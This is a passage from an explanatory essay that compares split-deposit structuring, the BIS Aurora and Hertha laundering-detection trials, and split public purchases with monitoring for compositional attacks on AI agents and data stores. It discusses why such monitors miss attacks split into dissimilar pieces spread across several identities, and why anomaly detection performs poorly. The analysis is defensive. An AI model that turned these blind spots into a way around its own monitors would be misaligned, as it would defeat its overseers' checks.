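In October 2014, the IRS stopped seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in unusual circumstances. The number of investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year, though it had already been falling. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the IRS replied to the audit that it had never broken the law, which doesn't distinguish between lawful and unlawful sources of money. That is a fair reading of the law, but it also shows the risk of making the splitting itself the offence,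 because investigators can then count a case as a success without finding any other harm.

### Monitoring across banks

A rolling total for one account misses money that criminals spread over many people's accounts at different banks. In two projects, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, has tested monitors that combine information from several banks. Both projects used synthetic data, meaning customers and payments that a program generated to resemble real ones.

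*Project Aurora* (BIS Innovation Hub, 2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The simulation included two kinds of money laundering, one that passed money through several layers of accounts and another, called smurfing, that split it into amounts below the reporting limit. The project then tested monitors with access to one institution's data, one country's data or all the data.

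| Monitor | Launderers detected |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules, one institution | up to 25% |
| Machine learning, one institution | more than 50% |
| Machine learning on the payment network, all countries | about 80% |

According to the project's summary, the new approach found up to three times as many launderers as the current one, but that gain reflects both a better method and a wider view of payments. Machine learning within a single institution already more than doubled the detection rate. The wider view seems to have mattered at least as much for false alarms. Compared with fixed rules at one institution, machine learning cut false alarms by about 40% using one institution's data and by about 75% using a whole country's.

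Banks can't freely share their customers' payment data with a central monitor, so the researchers also tested ways to protect it. The best model found about 75% of launderers when banks encrypted or blurred their data before pooling it across borders. It found slightly under 70% when banks kept their data and shared only what their models had learned, an approach that also tended to miss links between launderers at different institutions.

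The simulated laundering was easier to detect because no scheme lasted more than 14 days, every record was complete, and the patterns stayed the same over time. By comparison, the pieces of the xz backdoor arrived over several months.

*Project Hertha*, a joint project of the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, used a larger simulation with 1.8 million accounts, eight artificial banks and 308 million transactions over a year. About 1% of the accounts belonged to criminals, who followed ten patterns. The researchers trained their models on seven and held back three as "new" patterns.

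The study tested how much the operator of a payment system could add to banks' own monitoring. Each bank had all the data about its own customers. The operator had payments from every bank but only a few details about each, such as the time, the amount and a code in place of the customer's name. Every monitor flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. The table gives the percentage of criminal accounts each one found.

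| Monitor | Known patterns | New patterns | All patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52 | 33 | 44 |
| Payment system alone | 48 | 31 | 39 |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 57 | 41 | 49 |

The project reports an overall gain of 12%, or five percentage points. The scores helped most with new patterns and with schemes that ran through many accounts at many banks. Relying on the scores completely was worse than ignoring them. The best results came when the banks' own models learned from past investigations when to rely on them.

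Since the monitors flagged 1% of accounts and about 1% were criminal, the share of flags that were false roughly equals the share of criminal accounts missed. That would have been about 56% for the banks alone and 51% with the scores. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were false. When it flagged the most accounts, it found 51% of the criminal ones, but 73% of its flags were false.

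Hertha's simulation had no business accounts. Businesses made up most of the lawful cases in the IRS seizures, so the simulation left out the customers who are probably hardest to tell from criminals. In 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub announced a second phase of Aurora aimed at real-world trials, which could show whether the gains hold for real customers.

### Split purchases in public procurement

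Public bodies have a similar problem with their own spending. A small purchase often needs only one official's approval, while a large one requires competing bids. Suppose a school's manager may spend up to $10,000 without bids and needs desks worth $27,000. Three orders of $9,000 would each pass a check on single orders. The manager might be splitting the purchase to favour a friend's company or just to get the desks before term starts.

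Auditors usually look for split payments in the payment records afterwards. They group payments by buyer, supplier and date, and list the groups whose total exceeds the limit even though no single payment does. They may have to widen the groups, because two suppliers can have the same owner and two colleagues can place orders for the same office.

Auditors can also count payments by size. If an office made 40 payments between $9,000 and $10,000 but only six between $10,000 and $11,000, ordinary needs are unlikely to explain the difference. The count suggests that something is wrong in the office, but it doesn't identify which of the 40 payments were parts of a larger purchase.

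As with the rolling total, many of the groups on the list will be innocent. A school may order paper every month or call the same plumber for four separate leaks. So the auditor has to find out whether the buyer knew from the start everything that would be needed. A single quotation for all the desks, followed by three orders, would be good evidence of a split.

Rules against splitting purchases differ on whether intent matters. US federal purchasing rules have long forbidden officials to break up a purchase merely to avoid the requirements for larger ones. The European Union's 2014 procurement directive forbids splitting a purchase if the split takes it outside the directive's rules, unless objective reasons justify it. Under the EU wording, an auditor doesn't have to prove the buyer's motive. Not requiring that proof seems reasonable when the consequence is that someone has to ask for bids,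 but much less so when it is prison or the loss of a family's savings.

A software project could use a rule like the EU's and require reviewers to consider together all changes that affect the same permission within a few months, without accusing anyone of splitting them on purpose.

### How far the parallel goes

Money is much easier to monitor than notes or code because amounts can be added. A bank can keep a running dollar total for each account without comparing deposits in pairs. Changes A and B in the supplier example have no common unit, so they can't be added together to reveal the hole they create.

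Most structuring would also fail the leave-one-out test. If the dealer had skipped any one of the four deposits, the other three would still have totaled more than $28,000. Only a small split would pass, such as $12,000 in two equal parts. Structured deposits are interchangeable and look alike, which helps a monitor find them, whereas each piece of a compositional attack does a different job.

The parallel with split payments is closer when the harm is a quantity. The guard that stopped an agent from disclosing too much of a user's calendar kept a running total and had a known limit. A company could likewise limit how much an agent spends in a week, or how many customer records it copies. The monitor that adds up suspicion across AI accounts measures it in an invented unit.

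Banks also have to check who their customers are, but the xz attacker and the Chinese Wikipedia hoaxer each seem to have used several identities. An agent's memory may list the agent itself as the author of a note. Totals for each author are therefore of little use in these cases, and a law against splitting deters only people the authorities can find.

Hertha's results give another reason to doubt that looking for unusual writes is a good way to find attacks. Models trained on labelled examples of laundering found 39% of the criminal accounts. Models that only looked for anomalies found 6%, and 92% to 95% of their flags were false. Banks can train models on past investigations, but the public record contains almost no real compositional attacks on stores. A trained monitor for code would therefore have to learn mostly from attacks invented by researchers, much as Aurora and Hertha relied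 on invented criminals.

A software team defending a data store does have an advantage over a bank, because it can test a suspected combination of writes directly and undo it without determining anyone's motives. Bank investigators can't run an experiment to find out whether a series of deposits is laundering, and they often have to guess the customer's purpose.
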